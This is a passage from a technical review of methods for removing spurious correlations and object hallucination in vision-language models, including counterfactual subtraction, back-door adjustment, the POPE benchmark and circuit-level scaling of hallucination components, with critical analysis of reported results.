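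### Separating the cue from the evidence

A more selective approach subtracts only the spurious part of each input. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, tried this on sarcasm and sentiment detection in posts that combine text and an image. In the sarcasm dataset MMSD2.0, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often appear in posts labeled "sarcastic".

For the text, Wu and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the words that carry task-relevant meaning, because irrelevant material is harder to define. They masked those words and treated the rest as spurious context. For the image, they had a model write a neutral description and used its attention in late layers to find the most salient regions, which they then altered to leave the context. They acknowledge that attention may not identify spurious regions reliably. For instance, a mug in the middle of the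 picture may well be the most salient object, and the method would then treat it as core content and leave it out of the spurious part.

The simplest version works only at inference. It runs the model on the full post, on the image context alone and on the text context alone, and computes

$$\tilde{p} = p_0 - \alpha\, p_{\text{image}} - \beta\, p_{\text{text}},$$

with α and β tuned on validation data. A second version uses the stripped inputs as training examples and teaches the model to give a *wrong* label when it sees only the context. To avoid penalising helpful context, Wu and colleagues compare the probability of the correct label for the full post and for each context. They generally create a training example only if the context's probability is lower by more than 0.1.

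This test is a weak safeguard. An uninformative context gives a probability near 50% in a two-way choice, so the context passes the test whenever the model is confident and right about the full post. The model should then learn that the context is unrelated to the label, but the training pushes it towards the opposite label, which could create a new spurious correlation.

The full system has three copies of the model, called experts. One trains on ordinary posts, one also trains on image contexts with wrong labels, and one does the same with text contexts. A router, a small classifier based on CLIP, determines for each post whether to add the scores of the second and third experts to those of the first.

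| Qwen2-VL-7B | Sarcasm, accuracy | Sarcasm, F1 | Sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.7% | 85.5% | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| Subtraction at inference | 87.7% | 86.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Counterfactual training | 88.1% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Routed experts | 88.4% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 62.4% |

On sarcasm, counterfactual training alone achieved most of the improvement, without subtraction or extra runs at inference. On sentiment, subtraction contributed more of the accuracy gain. With InternVL2.5-4B, the full system raised accuracy by 1.1 points on sarcasm and 0.8 on sentiment. These results come from the datasets' ordinary test sets, so they don't show how the models would do if "weather" stopped predicting sarcasm.

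The router rarely used the debiasing experts, sending 93% of the sarcasm test posts to the general expert alone. By Wu and colleagues' criterion, 569 posts needed debiasing, and the router chose the right combination of experts for only 57 of them. With a perfect router, accuracy would be 92.4%, which they treat as an ideal upper bound. But their criterion uses the correct label, so the perfect router has information that no real router could have.

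### Subtracting the background inside CLIP

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, work on CLIP's vectors instead of the input. Their method needs no further training and only one run of the image encoder per picture:

1. It splits the image vector into a contribution *v_j* from each patch, using the same sum over attention heads as TextSpan.
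2. It gives each patch a background weight, 1 − max_c σ(*S(v_j, c)*), where *S* is the similarity to the text for class *c*. A patch that resembles none of the classes counts as background.
3. It averages the patches with these weights to get a background vector *b*. A similar average over the patches that resemble a class gives an object vector *o*.
4. It subtracts the background's score from the image's score: *S*(image, *c*) − λ̂*S(b, c)*, normally with λ̂ = 1.
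5. It mixes the object with other backgrounds *z_m*, as α*o* + (1 − α)*z_m*, scores each mixture, subtracts the score of *z_m* alone and averages the results.

The final score combines the results of the last two steps. The new backgrounds come from photographs of places, from other images in the same batch, or from sentences such as "A misty floodplain near a gravel path on a rainy day", which CLIP's text encoder turns into vectors.

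The fifth step is meant to answer what CLIP would predict if the bird were somewhere else. However, *S* is linear in the image vector. If λ̂ = 1 and one ignores a rescaling of the mixture, the result for each new background is

$$\alpha S(o, c) + (1-\alpha) S(z_m, c) - S(z_m, c) = \alpha\,[S(o, c) - S(z_m, c)].$$

This is the object's score minus the background's score, times a constant. CLIP never processes the bird in its new surroundings, so the calculation can't reveal how the encoder would combine them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their linear estimates may miss some spatial interactions.

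On Waterbirds the gains were large. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 64.9 / 34.6% | 77.2 / 50.9% | 75.7 / 52.5% | 77.6 / 41.3% |
| Location heads averaged out | 67.0 / 38.6% | 83.9 / 64.2% | 85.0 / 75.3% | 85.0 / 48.9% |
| Backgrounds from photographs | 80.0 / 79.2% | 86.4 / 70.9% | 91.1 / 82.1% | 88.2 / 63.4% |
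| Backgrounds from the batch | 81.9 / 71.8% | 85.4 / 82.7% | 90.7 / 85.7% | 87.7 / 67.5% |
| Backgrounds from sentences | 83.7 / 65.7% | 89.5 / 67.1% | 91.9 / 80.8% | 88.7 / 68.4% |

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Peng and colleagues report the best of their runs and chose the 16 types of place for the first variant by looking at the backgrounds in the dataset. The content of the backgrounds does matter. Replacing them with random vectors lowered average accuracy to 59.9% in ViT-B/16 and 69.6% in ViT-H/14, well below unchanged CLIP.

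Subtraction can lower accuracy where the background is a useful clue. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on water fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and variant, by as much as 14.5 points. This group became the worst in four of the twelve, though it was not the worst in any unchanged model. By comparison, when Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the location heads of a ViT-L model, accuracy on this group fell by only one point.

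Peng and colleagues try to protect useful context. In their account, the image vector contains parts due to the object, the background, and the two occurring together. They aim to subtract only the background's part, and the original image keeps a weight of 20 to 40% in the final score. But the background's part can also be useful, as with the grebe on the lake.

The method can also misidentify background patches. As in CIGMA's search for the foreground, it can count water as part of the object if the model associates water with waterbirds, so the subtraction is most likely to miss the patches with the strongest spurious link. Even a true background patch may hold some information about the bird, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

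On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading backgrounds and objects, the better method depended on the kind of image. In ViT-L/14, when only the background was misleading, averaging out heads raised accuracy from 32.8% to 44.8%, while the sentence variant raised it to 36.0%. On cars in their usual surroundings, the sentence variant raised accuracy from 80.4% to 88.4%, while averaging out heads lowered it to 66.0%.

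### Editing one direction and checking the picture

Instead of subtracting a score, one can edit the embedding, turn it back into a picture and look at what changed. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, do this with a method called DiDAE. It starts from a set of directions *v_k* in the embedding space of a frozen image encoder, such as CLIP's. These can come from labelled attributes, from the main axes of variation in the data, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding with a few directions out of thousands. An edit changes the embedding's coefficient on one direction from *c_k* to *c′_k*:

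$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k.$$

The new coefficient is the highest or lowest value found in a validation set, which keeps the edit within the observed range along that direction, though the edited embedding as a whole may still be unusual. A diffusion model then renders *z′* as a picture with the same pose and layout as the original.

Bender and colleagues repair a classifier using edited pictures that change its answer. A teacher decides whether each edit changed the feature that defines the class or only a spurious one. If only a spurious feature changed, they add the picture to the training set with its original label, then train the classifier on the enlarged set. The teacher's check guards against training the classifier to ignore legitimate evidence. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, which would rarely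 be available in practice.

The researchers measure success by gain, which is roughly the share of the remaining error that the repair removes. Every combination of class and cue counts equally. In Square, a synthetic dataset, the brightness of a square correlates with the brightness of the background. In CelebA, the misleading cue is again gender. All figures in the table come from a single run.

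| Classifier and repair | Gain on Square | Gain on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network, teacher judges each picture | 79.2% | 32.7% |
| Separate network, teacher judges each direction once | 80.1% | 20.9% |
| Linear classifier on the embedding, teacher judges each picture | 84.7% | 70.6% |
| Linear classifier, spurious direction removed instead | 53.4% | 22.6% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to subtraction. Removing the spurious direction from the embedding and retraining the linear classifier helped much less than training on edited pictures. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the encoder spreading a concept over several directions, so that removing one leaves the rest. The counterfactual pictures can teach the classifier to ignore the concept wherever the encoder represents it.

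Rendering the edits also shows when a change in the embedding has no clear counterpart in the picture. The researchers planted a spurious cue by training a classifier to separate fireboats from lifeboats on photographs in which water jets revealed the class. They then searched a public set of 6,144 directions for those that affected the classifier. In the embedding space, edits along the water-jet direction changed the predicted class for 444 images. After rendering, 92 still changed the real classifier's prediction and showed the intended change when encoded again. For a direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire", the number fell from 309 to 4. Peng and colleagues don't check their recombined vectors this way.

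For the fireboat classifier, the teacher was the first author, who marked the water jet and two other directions as spurious. Training on the edited images raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one.

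## Adjusting for a confounder inside the model

Back-door adjustment needs no counterfactual input. It estimates the result of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. Suppose *Z* is a confounder in the statistical sense, a common cause of *X* and *Y*. Under conditions given below,

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\, P(z).$$

The ordinary conditional probability differs only in its weights:

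$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\, P(z \mid X).$$

Adjustment therefore replaces the frequency of *z* among cases with this value of *X* with its frequency among all cases.

*Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* (Cornille, Laenen and Moens, 2022) explains the formula with rain clouds, umbrellas and puddles. The example below replaces puddles with wet hair, because an umbrella can prevent wet hair. It uses invented figures for 1,000 photographs, each showing one person, with 400 taken in the rain.

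| People with wet hair | Rain | No rain | All photographs | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 96 of 320 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 98 of 360 (27%) | 15% |
| No umbrella | 48 of 80 (60%) | 28 of 560 (5%) | 76 of 640 (12%) | 27% |

People with umbrellas have wet hair more than twice as often as people without, but 89% of people with umbrellas are standing in the rain, compared with 12.5% of those without. To adjust for rain, we recalculate each group's rate of wet hair as if 40% of the group, the overall share, were in the rain. The adjusted rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% with an umbrella and 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27% without one, so the misleading correlation reverses.

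The formula gives the right answer only if several things are true:

- Someone has identified the confounder and measured it. Here, each photograph needs a record of whether it was raining.
- The measured variables block every path between *X* and *Y* that has an arrow into *X*. If children carry fewer umbrellas and also wet their hair in fountains, adjusting for rain alone is not enough.
- None of these variables is an effect of *X*. An umbrella also keeps shoulders dry, so adjusting for wet shoulders would hide part of its benefit.
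- Every combination occurs in the data. Without the 40 umbrellas on dry days, there would be no way to estimate the 5% in that cell.

Adjusting for every available variable can create a spurious correlation where there was none. The sum over confounder values also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 terms with ten confounders that can each be present or absent.

### A dictionary of possible confounders

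Image collections rarely come with a list of confounders, so some researchers have tried using the model to find them among the objects in its training images. The idea began with VC-R-CNN, a vision model. *DeVLBert* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to images with captions, and Cornille and colleagues later named the technique AutoDeconfounding.

DeVLBert is ViLBERT, an earlier image-text transformer, with an additional task during pretraining. Its developers first compute the average feature vector *z_c* of every class *c* of object or word, and call the collection a confounder dictionary. For each word or image region, the model then forms the sum

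$$f_z = \sum_c \alpha_c\, P(c)\, z_c,$$

where *P(c)* reflects how often the class occurs and *α_c* is an attention weight that is supposed to be large for confounders. From this sum the model has to identify the word or region. The extra parts serve only to shape the other weights during pretraining, and the finished model does not use them.

Cornille and colleagues asked whether this computation equals the back-door formula, whether the reported gains come from it, and whether the attention weights pick out real confounders.

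It equals the formula only under further assumptions. If a rain cloud and a sprinkler are both confounders, the formula has four terms: both present, neither present, and each present without the other. The dictionary has only two, one for each object's presence. Cornille and colleagues prove that the results agree, apart from scaling, if the confounders are independent of one another and the averaged vector can distinguish every combination. Independence is doubtful even in this example, since few people run a sprinkler in the rain. Even under these assumptions, DeVLBert departs from the formula because its prediction uses only *f_z*, not *X*.

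To avoid running the model for every *z*, the technique also makes an approximation by averaging the confounders before the softmax instead of averaging the resulting probabilities. For the umbrella figures, this gives 11% and 17% instead of 15% and 27%. The direction is still right, but the estimated benefit of an umbrella shrinks by half.

The original comparison also favoured DeVLBert for reasons unrelated to confounders. DeVLBert had trained for 24 epochs, or passes through the data, and had to reconstruct more hidden image regions in the second half, while ViLBERT had trained for only 10 epochs. Cornille and colleagues trained both for 24 epochs with the same settings, five times each. They also trained a version without *P(c)*, and one that replaced *P(c)* with the frequency of *c* among examples containing the item that the model has to identify. This replacement brings back the kind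 of weight, *P(z | X)*, that adjustment is meant to remove.

| | Image retrieval | Retrieval without fine-tuning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, as reported | 58.2% | 31.9% | 70.9% |
| DeVLBert, as reported | 61.6% | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| ViLBERT, retrained | 62.1% | 34.2% | 70.5% |
| DeVLBert, retrained | 61.1% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| DeVLBert without *P(c)* | 61.1% | 34.1% | 70.8% |
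| DeVLBert with *P(c)* replaced | 63.7% | 32.4% | 70.3% |

With equal training, ViLBERT overtook DeVLBert at image retrieval, and DeVLBert's lead at retrieval without fine-tuning fell from 4.1 points to 1.0. Cornille and colleagues conclude that the reported gains may come mainly from the training schedule. The evidence for this is less clear in question answering, where DeVLBert kept its full lead of 0.6 points, about three times the standard error over five runs. The two altered versions scored a little lower on this task, but each score comes from a single run, and neither version did worse at ordinary retrieval.

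To test the attention weights, they had five crowd workers judge each of 1,000 pairs of objects that often appear together. The workers decided whether one object's presence causes the other's or something else explains both, and at least four agreed on 595 pairs. The researchers then checked whether DeVLBert's attention ranked true causes above other objects. The retrained models scored 0.81 on average, compared with about 0.71 for a random ranking. The model that Zhang and colleagues had released scored 0.68, slightly worse than random, although it was better than the retrained models at retrieval without fine-tuning. On average it gave more than 90% of its attention to "butter knife", whether the object was a man, a building or the sky. A model can evidently do well on these tasks without finding confounders or adjusting for them.

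### Causal-LLaVA: object averages in LLaVA

*Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) uses the same kind of dictionary to reduce object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the image. For example, LLaVA may report chairs when an image shows only a table, because most tables in its training images have chairs around them.

To see where this association arises, Hu and colleagues averaged LLaVA's representations of each kind of object and plotted "dining table" with the ten objects that most often accompany it. The points were spread out after CLIP's frozen image encoder but close together after the projector, which converts image features for the language model. They stayed close through the early and middle layers, spread out somewhat around layer 30, and were close again in layer 40, the last. The plots suggest that the projector learns the association during LLaVA's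 own training, although they compress thousands of dimensions into three.

The researchers therefore treat co-occurring objects as confounders that influence both the image's representation and the words LLaVA produces. They built a dictionary *D* of average object vectors from 5,000 samples of the training data, using a model that had completed a tenth of an epoch. Their projector then adds a mixture of these vectors to its usual output:

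$$S = g(F) + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F (D W_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) D W_v W_o.$$

Here *F* holds the image features, *g* is LLaVA's original projector, *d* is the length of the vectors, and the *W* matrices are learned. A module in the language model's final layer adds two similar mixtures, one from a dictionary of visual averages and one from a dictionary of textual averages.

This differs from the back-door formula, which would weight the entries by *P(z)*. Because *P(z)* is the same for every image, the mixture would then be a constant vector. Hu and colleagues state in their appendix that they make the weights depend on the input to prevent this, because a constant would limit what the model can represent. But input-dependent weights are what distinguish *P(Y | X)* from *P(Y | do(X))*. If the module gives "chair" a large weight when the input contains a table, its weights resemble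 those in the unadjusted umbrella figures, where rain makes up 89% of the cases with umbrellas.

They also leave CLIP's encoder unadjusted, arguing that it was trained on diverse data and stays frozen. CLIP's results on Waterbirds cast doubt on this argument.

The modules reduced hallucination only slightly. The table's first row is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and the second is the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. MME perception is a benchmark score for visual tasks, where higher is better.

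| | LLaVA, 7B | LLaVA, 13B | LLaVA-1.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an absent object | 33.0% → 30.9% | 30.3% → 28.2% | 52.1% → 51.4% |
| Mentioned objects that are absent | 9.5% → 9.2% | 8.7% → 8.5% | 14.9% → 14.8% |
| Objects in the image that captions mention | 65.6% → 65.9% | 65.9% → 66.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| MME perception | 714 → 757 | 711 → 872 | 1,509 → 1,522 |

The captions mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, so they did not avoid errors by naming fewer objects. The paper highlights a 22.6% rise in the MME score, but that figure is for the 13-billion-parameter model alone. LLaVA-1.5, the strongest of the three models, gained 0.9%.

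It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the dictionary. For the original LLaVA models, Hu and colleagues doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training to accommodate the larger projector. They don't report results for a plain LLaVA trained with these settings. Cornille and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the evidence for DeVLBert.

The ablations show that both modules contribute. In the 7B model, the final-layer module alone lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 33.0% to 32.7%, the projector module alone lowered it to 31.9%, and the two together lowered it to 30.9%. But none of the ablations replaces the object averages with random vectors, which would show whether the dictionary's contents matter or the extra parameters alone are enough.

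For real confounders, the paper offers more plots, in which "dining table" moves away from the objects it usually appears with. It does not break down the hallucinations by how often objects appear together, so it remains unknown whether the hallucinations that disappeared were of commonly paired objects, such as a chair beside a table.

### MMCI: borrowing shortcuts from other clips

Causal-LLaVA has a list of object classes, but in sentiment analysis of video clips the confounder could be a frequent word, the speaker's identity, the background colour or a mixture of these. Sun and colleagues designed CLUE for this same task. MMCI, the method Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) present in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, treats the confounder as a single unobserved variable and approximates the sum over *z* with material from other clips.

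For each clip, the network produces a "causal" representation *c* and a "shortcut" representation *s*, using two sets of attention weights that add up to one on every connection. It trains the causal part to predict the sentiment *y* and the shortcut part to give every sentiment class the same probability. Then it combines each clip's causal part with shortcut parts drawn at random from the same training batch, and penalises the error

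$$\frac{1}{N K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(y_i - \Phi(c_i + s_k)\right)^2,$$

where Φ is the predictor, *N* the number of clips and *K* the number of shortcut parts. After training, only the causal part is used.

This is closer to the formula than Causal-LLaVA is in one respect, because the choice of *s_k* does not depend on the clip. However, the sum covers few values, as a MOSI batch has eight clips, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may miss some shortcut contexts. The error term also pushes the model toward the same answer for every *s_k*, whereas the formula averages over answers that can vary with *z*.

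It is also doubtful whether *s* can represent the confounder. In MOSI's training clips, the word "also" is a shortcut because it often accompanies positive sentiment. But the shortcut part is trained to contain no information about sentiment, so training may remove "also" from *s* and leave it in the causal part, where the adjustment can't correct for it.

MMCI still did better when the correlations changed. On the shifted MOSI test, it separated negative clips from all others with 81.2% accuracy. ITHP, a method without causal adjustment that uses the same text encoder, reached 79.5%, and the best CLUE model reached 78.8%.

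One of Jiang and colleagues' ablations resembles the test in which Cornille and colleagues replaced *P(c)*. Pairing each causal part with the shortcut from its own clip, rather than from a random one, lowered accuracy on the ordinary MOSI test from 87.4% to 86.6%. Accuracy was 85.1% without any recombination. Random mixing therefore accounts for 0.8 points of the 2.3-point gain, and the rest remains when each clip keeps its own shortcut. An ablation on the shifted test would be more informative, because removing a spurious correlation should matter most there.

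### CausalMM: replacing the attention

In *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) correct a model's output without retraining it. They treat modality priors as the confounder. These priors, which include the language prior, are tendencies stored in the weights of the vision encoder and the language model. In their diagram, the priors *M* influence both the attention *A* and the output *O*, which creates the back-door path *A ← M → O*.

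Their method, CausalMM, runs the model again with counterfactual attention scores:

| Pattern | What replaces the real scores | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Random | random numbers | vision encoder and language model |
| Uniform | the average score everywhere | vision encoder and language model |
| Reversed | the highest score minus each score | vision encoder and language model |
| Shuffled | the same scores at random image positions | vision encoder only |

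Word order matters in the language model, so Zhou and colleagues do not shuffle its attention. Random attention gave the best results. In the language model, replacing attention worked best in the early to middle layers.

Let *ℓ_i* be the normal score of word *i*, and let *ℓ_i^V* and *ℓ_i^L* be its scores when the vision encoder or the language model has counterfactual attention. The combined score is

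$$\ell_i + \gamma\left[(\ell_i - \ell_i^{V}) + (\ell_i - \ell_i^{L})\right],$$

where γ sets the strength. (The published rule has further terms, but they are the same for every word and don't change the ranking.) For an invented example with γ = 1, suppose the question is whether a picture of the sea shows a boat, and it does not:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Random attention in the vision encoder | 2.1 | 1.2 |
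| Random attention in the language model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Combined score | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The score for "yes" hardly depends on where the model looks, while the score for "no" does, so the combination favours "no".

This method uses the same subtraction as the previous section, but it disturbs the attention instead of adding noise to the image. An appendix derives the back-door formula, but the combined score includes neither a sum over priors nor an estimate of *P(m)*. It doesn't need them, because the researchers set the attention themselves, which already cuts the path from *M* to *A*. The priors are also part of the weights, so they are the same for every image that a given model processes and can't make attention and output correlate across images. Calling the priors a confounder therefore adds nothing to the calculation, although the subtraction may still be useful.

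The main test, POPE, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in general ("popular"), or because they often appear with objects that are in the image ("adversarial"). The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, averaged over three image collections. OPERA and AGLA are other methods that change how a model produces its answers without retraining it.

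| LLaVA-1.5 on POPE | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.7% | 79.7% | 76.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 86.1% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| OPERA | 88.6% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| AGLA | 88.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| CausalMM, vision encoder only | 87.2% | 83.1% | 78.6% |
| CausalMM, language model only | 86.8% | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| CausalMM, both | 88.8% | 85.1% | 80.4% |

The adversarial questions are the most similar to the problem of tables and chairs, and AGLA did slightly better on them. The full method improved InstructBLIP by 5.7 to 7.5 points. Zhou and colleagues replaced only the language model's attention in Chameleon, which improved by 3.3 to 8.1 points.

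They also report gains of 143.7 points across the six measures of VLind-Bench, a test of language priors, and of up to 164 points on MME. In Qwen2-VL, the MME score for reading text rose from 147.5 to 170.0, while the score for landmarks hardly changed. Longer answers improved very little, with GPT-4o's overall rating of response quality rising from 84.7 to 85.0.

Part of the gain on POPE may be unrelated to priors. In the baseline, the unchanged model samples its words randomly. Even if the counterfactual scores were equal for all words, and so carried no information, the combined score would multiply every gap between words by 1 + 2γ, and the likeliest answer would be chosen more often. (The printed rule always selects the top-scoring word, although Zhou and colleagues also state that they sample in all cases.) The paper does not include a comparison with an unchanged model that always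 gives its highest-scoring answer, which would help separate this effect from that of the counterfactual attention.

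## Object hallucination: finding and scaling down the components behind it

Object hallucination is partly a spurious-correlation problem, as when LLaVA reports chairs beside a bare table. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, counted the objects that four early models invented when describing MSCOCO photographs. In photographs with a dining table, 56 to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. Across all photographs, 42 to 55% were among the ten most common kinds overall. Counts like these cannot fully separate a link between two objects from a general tendency to name common ones.

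Editing an image can show whether one object causes a model to hallucinate others that usually appear with it. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced one object in a photograph with something that rarely appears in such a setting. They then asked about absent objects that usually accompany the original one. Accuracy on these questions rose in every model, by 0.2 to 10.2 percentage points, so the original object had caused some of the errors. In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the error rate fell only from 18.9% to 17.8%. These changes may understate the role of co-occurrence, because the rest of the scene stays in place. *HII-DPO* (2026) describes models that still report an object after its removal from the picture, because the remaining scene suggests it.

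### The POPE benchmark

Li and colleagues also created POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the yes/no test that Zhou and colleagues used to evaluate CausalMM. It has become the standard benchmark. Each of its three splits (random, popular and adversarial) has 3,000 questions about the same 500 MSCOCO photographs, with three questions per photograph about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The splits differ only in the choice of absent objects, and the adversarial split uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% on the random split, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

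Recall is the share of present objects that a model says are present, and the hallucination rate is the share of absent objects that it says are present. A model can improve one rate but worsen the other by changing how readily it answers "yes". The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions, which gave it almost perfect recall but an accuracy of 50.8%.

Small differences in POPE scores should be interpreted cautiously. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the labels and found that 2.2% of the supposedly absent objects in the adversarial split were present, and another 7.3% were ambiguous. Scores also depend on which tokens researchers count as "yes" and "no". In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) first compared the scores of two tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produces at the answer position, because its answers start with a space.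 Including the tokens with a leading space raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 76.1% to 82.2%.

### Sorting components into two pathways

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues traced object hallucinations in five models, using 1,000 adversarial questions for each. They added noise to all the image tokens entering the language model, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens. This reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing. Then they restored one component *C* at a time, either a layer's whole attention block or its feed-forward block, and measured its indirect effect, IE(*C*), on the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one.

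Next, they compared each component's effects on questions the model had answered correctly with its effects on questions where it had hallucinated. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They kept components whose |*d*| exceeded 0.3 and whose difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many components. Those with larger effects on correct answers made up the "grounding pathway", and those with larger effects on hallucinated answers made up the "hallucination pathway".

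| Model | Components tested | Grounding | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 |

Grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, while hallucination components were mostly in early layers and near both ends of the network. Both groups still appeared when the researchers changed the threshold to 0.25 or 0.35, although the size of InternVL3-14B's hallucination pathway changed from 16 components to 20 at 0.25 and 9 at 0.35.

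The "pathways" are groups of components that each passed a statistical test separately, rather than routes through the network. They are large, covering from 36% of all components in Qwen3-VL to 75% in LLaVA. The answers sorted as "hallucinated" may also include cases where the model missed an object. Errors made up 13.4% of LLaVA's answers in this experiment, which is closer to its overall error rate in the later tests (11.5%) than to its hallucination rate (5.0%).

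The label "hallucination" also needs evidence from outside the trace. A positive indirect effect always means a push towards the correct answer, and in four of the five models, restoring a hallucination component on hallucinated questions moved the score slightly in that direction on average, by 0.01 to 0.22. These components stand out because restoring them helped more, or did less harm, on hallucinated questions than on other questions. Testing whether they cause errors requires changing them.

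### Joint effects and a change of sign

To find out whether the components in a pathway do separate work, Liu, Zhong and colleagues restored all of them together. Suppose that restoring one component raises the score by 1.8, restoring another raises it by 1.5, and restoring both raises it by 2.1. Independent contributions would add up to 3.3. The shortfall of 1.2 suggests that the two supply some of the same information, so the second adds little once the first is back. The researchers measured this with the ratio

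$$\frac{|\mathrm{IE}(\text{all together})|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{IE}(C_i)|},$$

which is 2.1/3.3, or 0.64, in the example. A ratio below 1 counts as redundancy, and a ratio above 1 means that the components achieve more together than separately. Across the five models, both pathways and both groups of answers, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, with a mean of 0.32.

Such low values can also occur without redundancy, when positive and negative effects partly cancel. If two components had effects of +1.8 and −1.5 that simply added up, their joint effect would be 0.3 and the ratio 0.09, although neither duplicates the other. In Llama-3.2, 61% of the grounding components' effects on correct answers were positive. If all the effects were the same size and simply added up, the ratio would be 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, which matches the measured value. In Qwen3-VL, 83% were positive. The same calculation gives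 0.66, well above the measured 0.37, so overlapping information is more likely there.

Components that work in sequence can also produce a low ratio. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out, a late component restored from the clean run already reflects everything that earlier components passed to it. Restoring an earlier one as well then adds little. Whether components are sequential or duplicates matters for a repair, because weakening one component in a sequence can be enough, whereas a duplicate would keep working after the other was weakened.

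The effects of changing components one at a time don't generally predict the effect of changing them together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching a group of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger subset. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads lowered the score by 3.68 on average, less than replacing the outputs of only 26 of them.

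The grounding components also had opposite effects on correct and hallucinated answers. On correct answers, restoring one moved the score towards the correct answer by 0.13 to 1.59 on average, depending on the model. On hallucinated answers, it moved the score towards the wrong answer by 0.07 to 1.08. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that a language prior redirects what these components encode.

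The experiment's design offers a simpler explanation. The restored values come from the clean run, in which the model gave the wrong answer. Any component that carries the model's decision, right or wrong, will push towards the correct answer in one group and away from it in the other. The sorting also favours such components, because it selects for larger effects on correct answers. The change of sign therefore doesn't show that a language prior is responsible.

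### Scaling the components down

The researchers multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 whenever the model ran. They chose the factor for each model using 100 questions that they had not used for patching, and kept another 400 such questions for the test.

| Model | Components scaled | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | all 12, by 0.25 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% |
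| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | strongest 10, by 0.5 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | all 20, by 0.5 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | all 6, by 0.5 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | all 16, by 0.5 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% |

The largest relative reduction was 76%, in Llama-3.2. In LLaVA, halving all 30 components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the researchers scaled only the ten with the largest |*d*|. LLaVA's improvement was about four questions out of 200, and halving only the top three or five raised the hallucination rate to 6.5%.

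Some of these figures cannot come from 400 questions. An accuracy of 84.6% would require 338.4 correct answers out of 400, but it is exactly 423 out of 500. The results for Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2 and InternVL3-8B all fit 500 questions, so they may include the 100 used to choose the factor. If so, this probably inflates the results only slightly, because there were only four factors to choose from.

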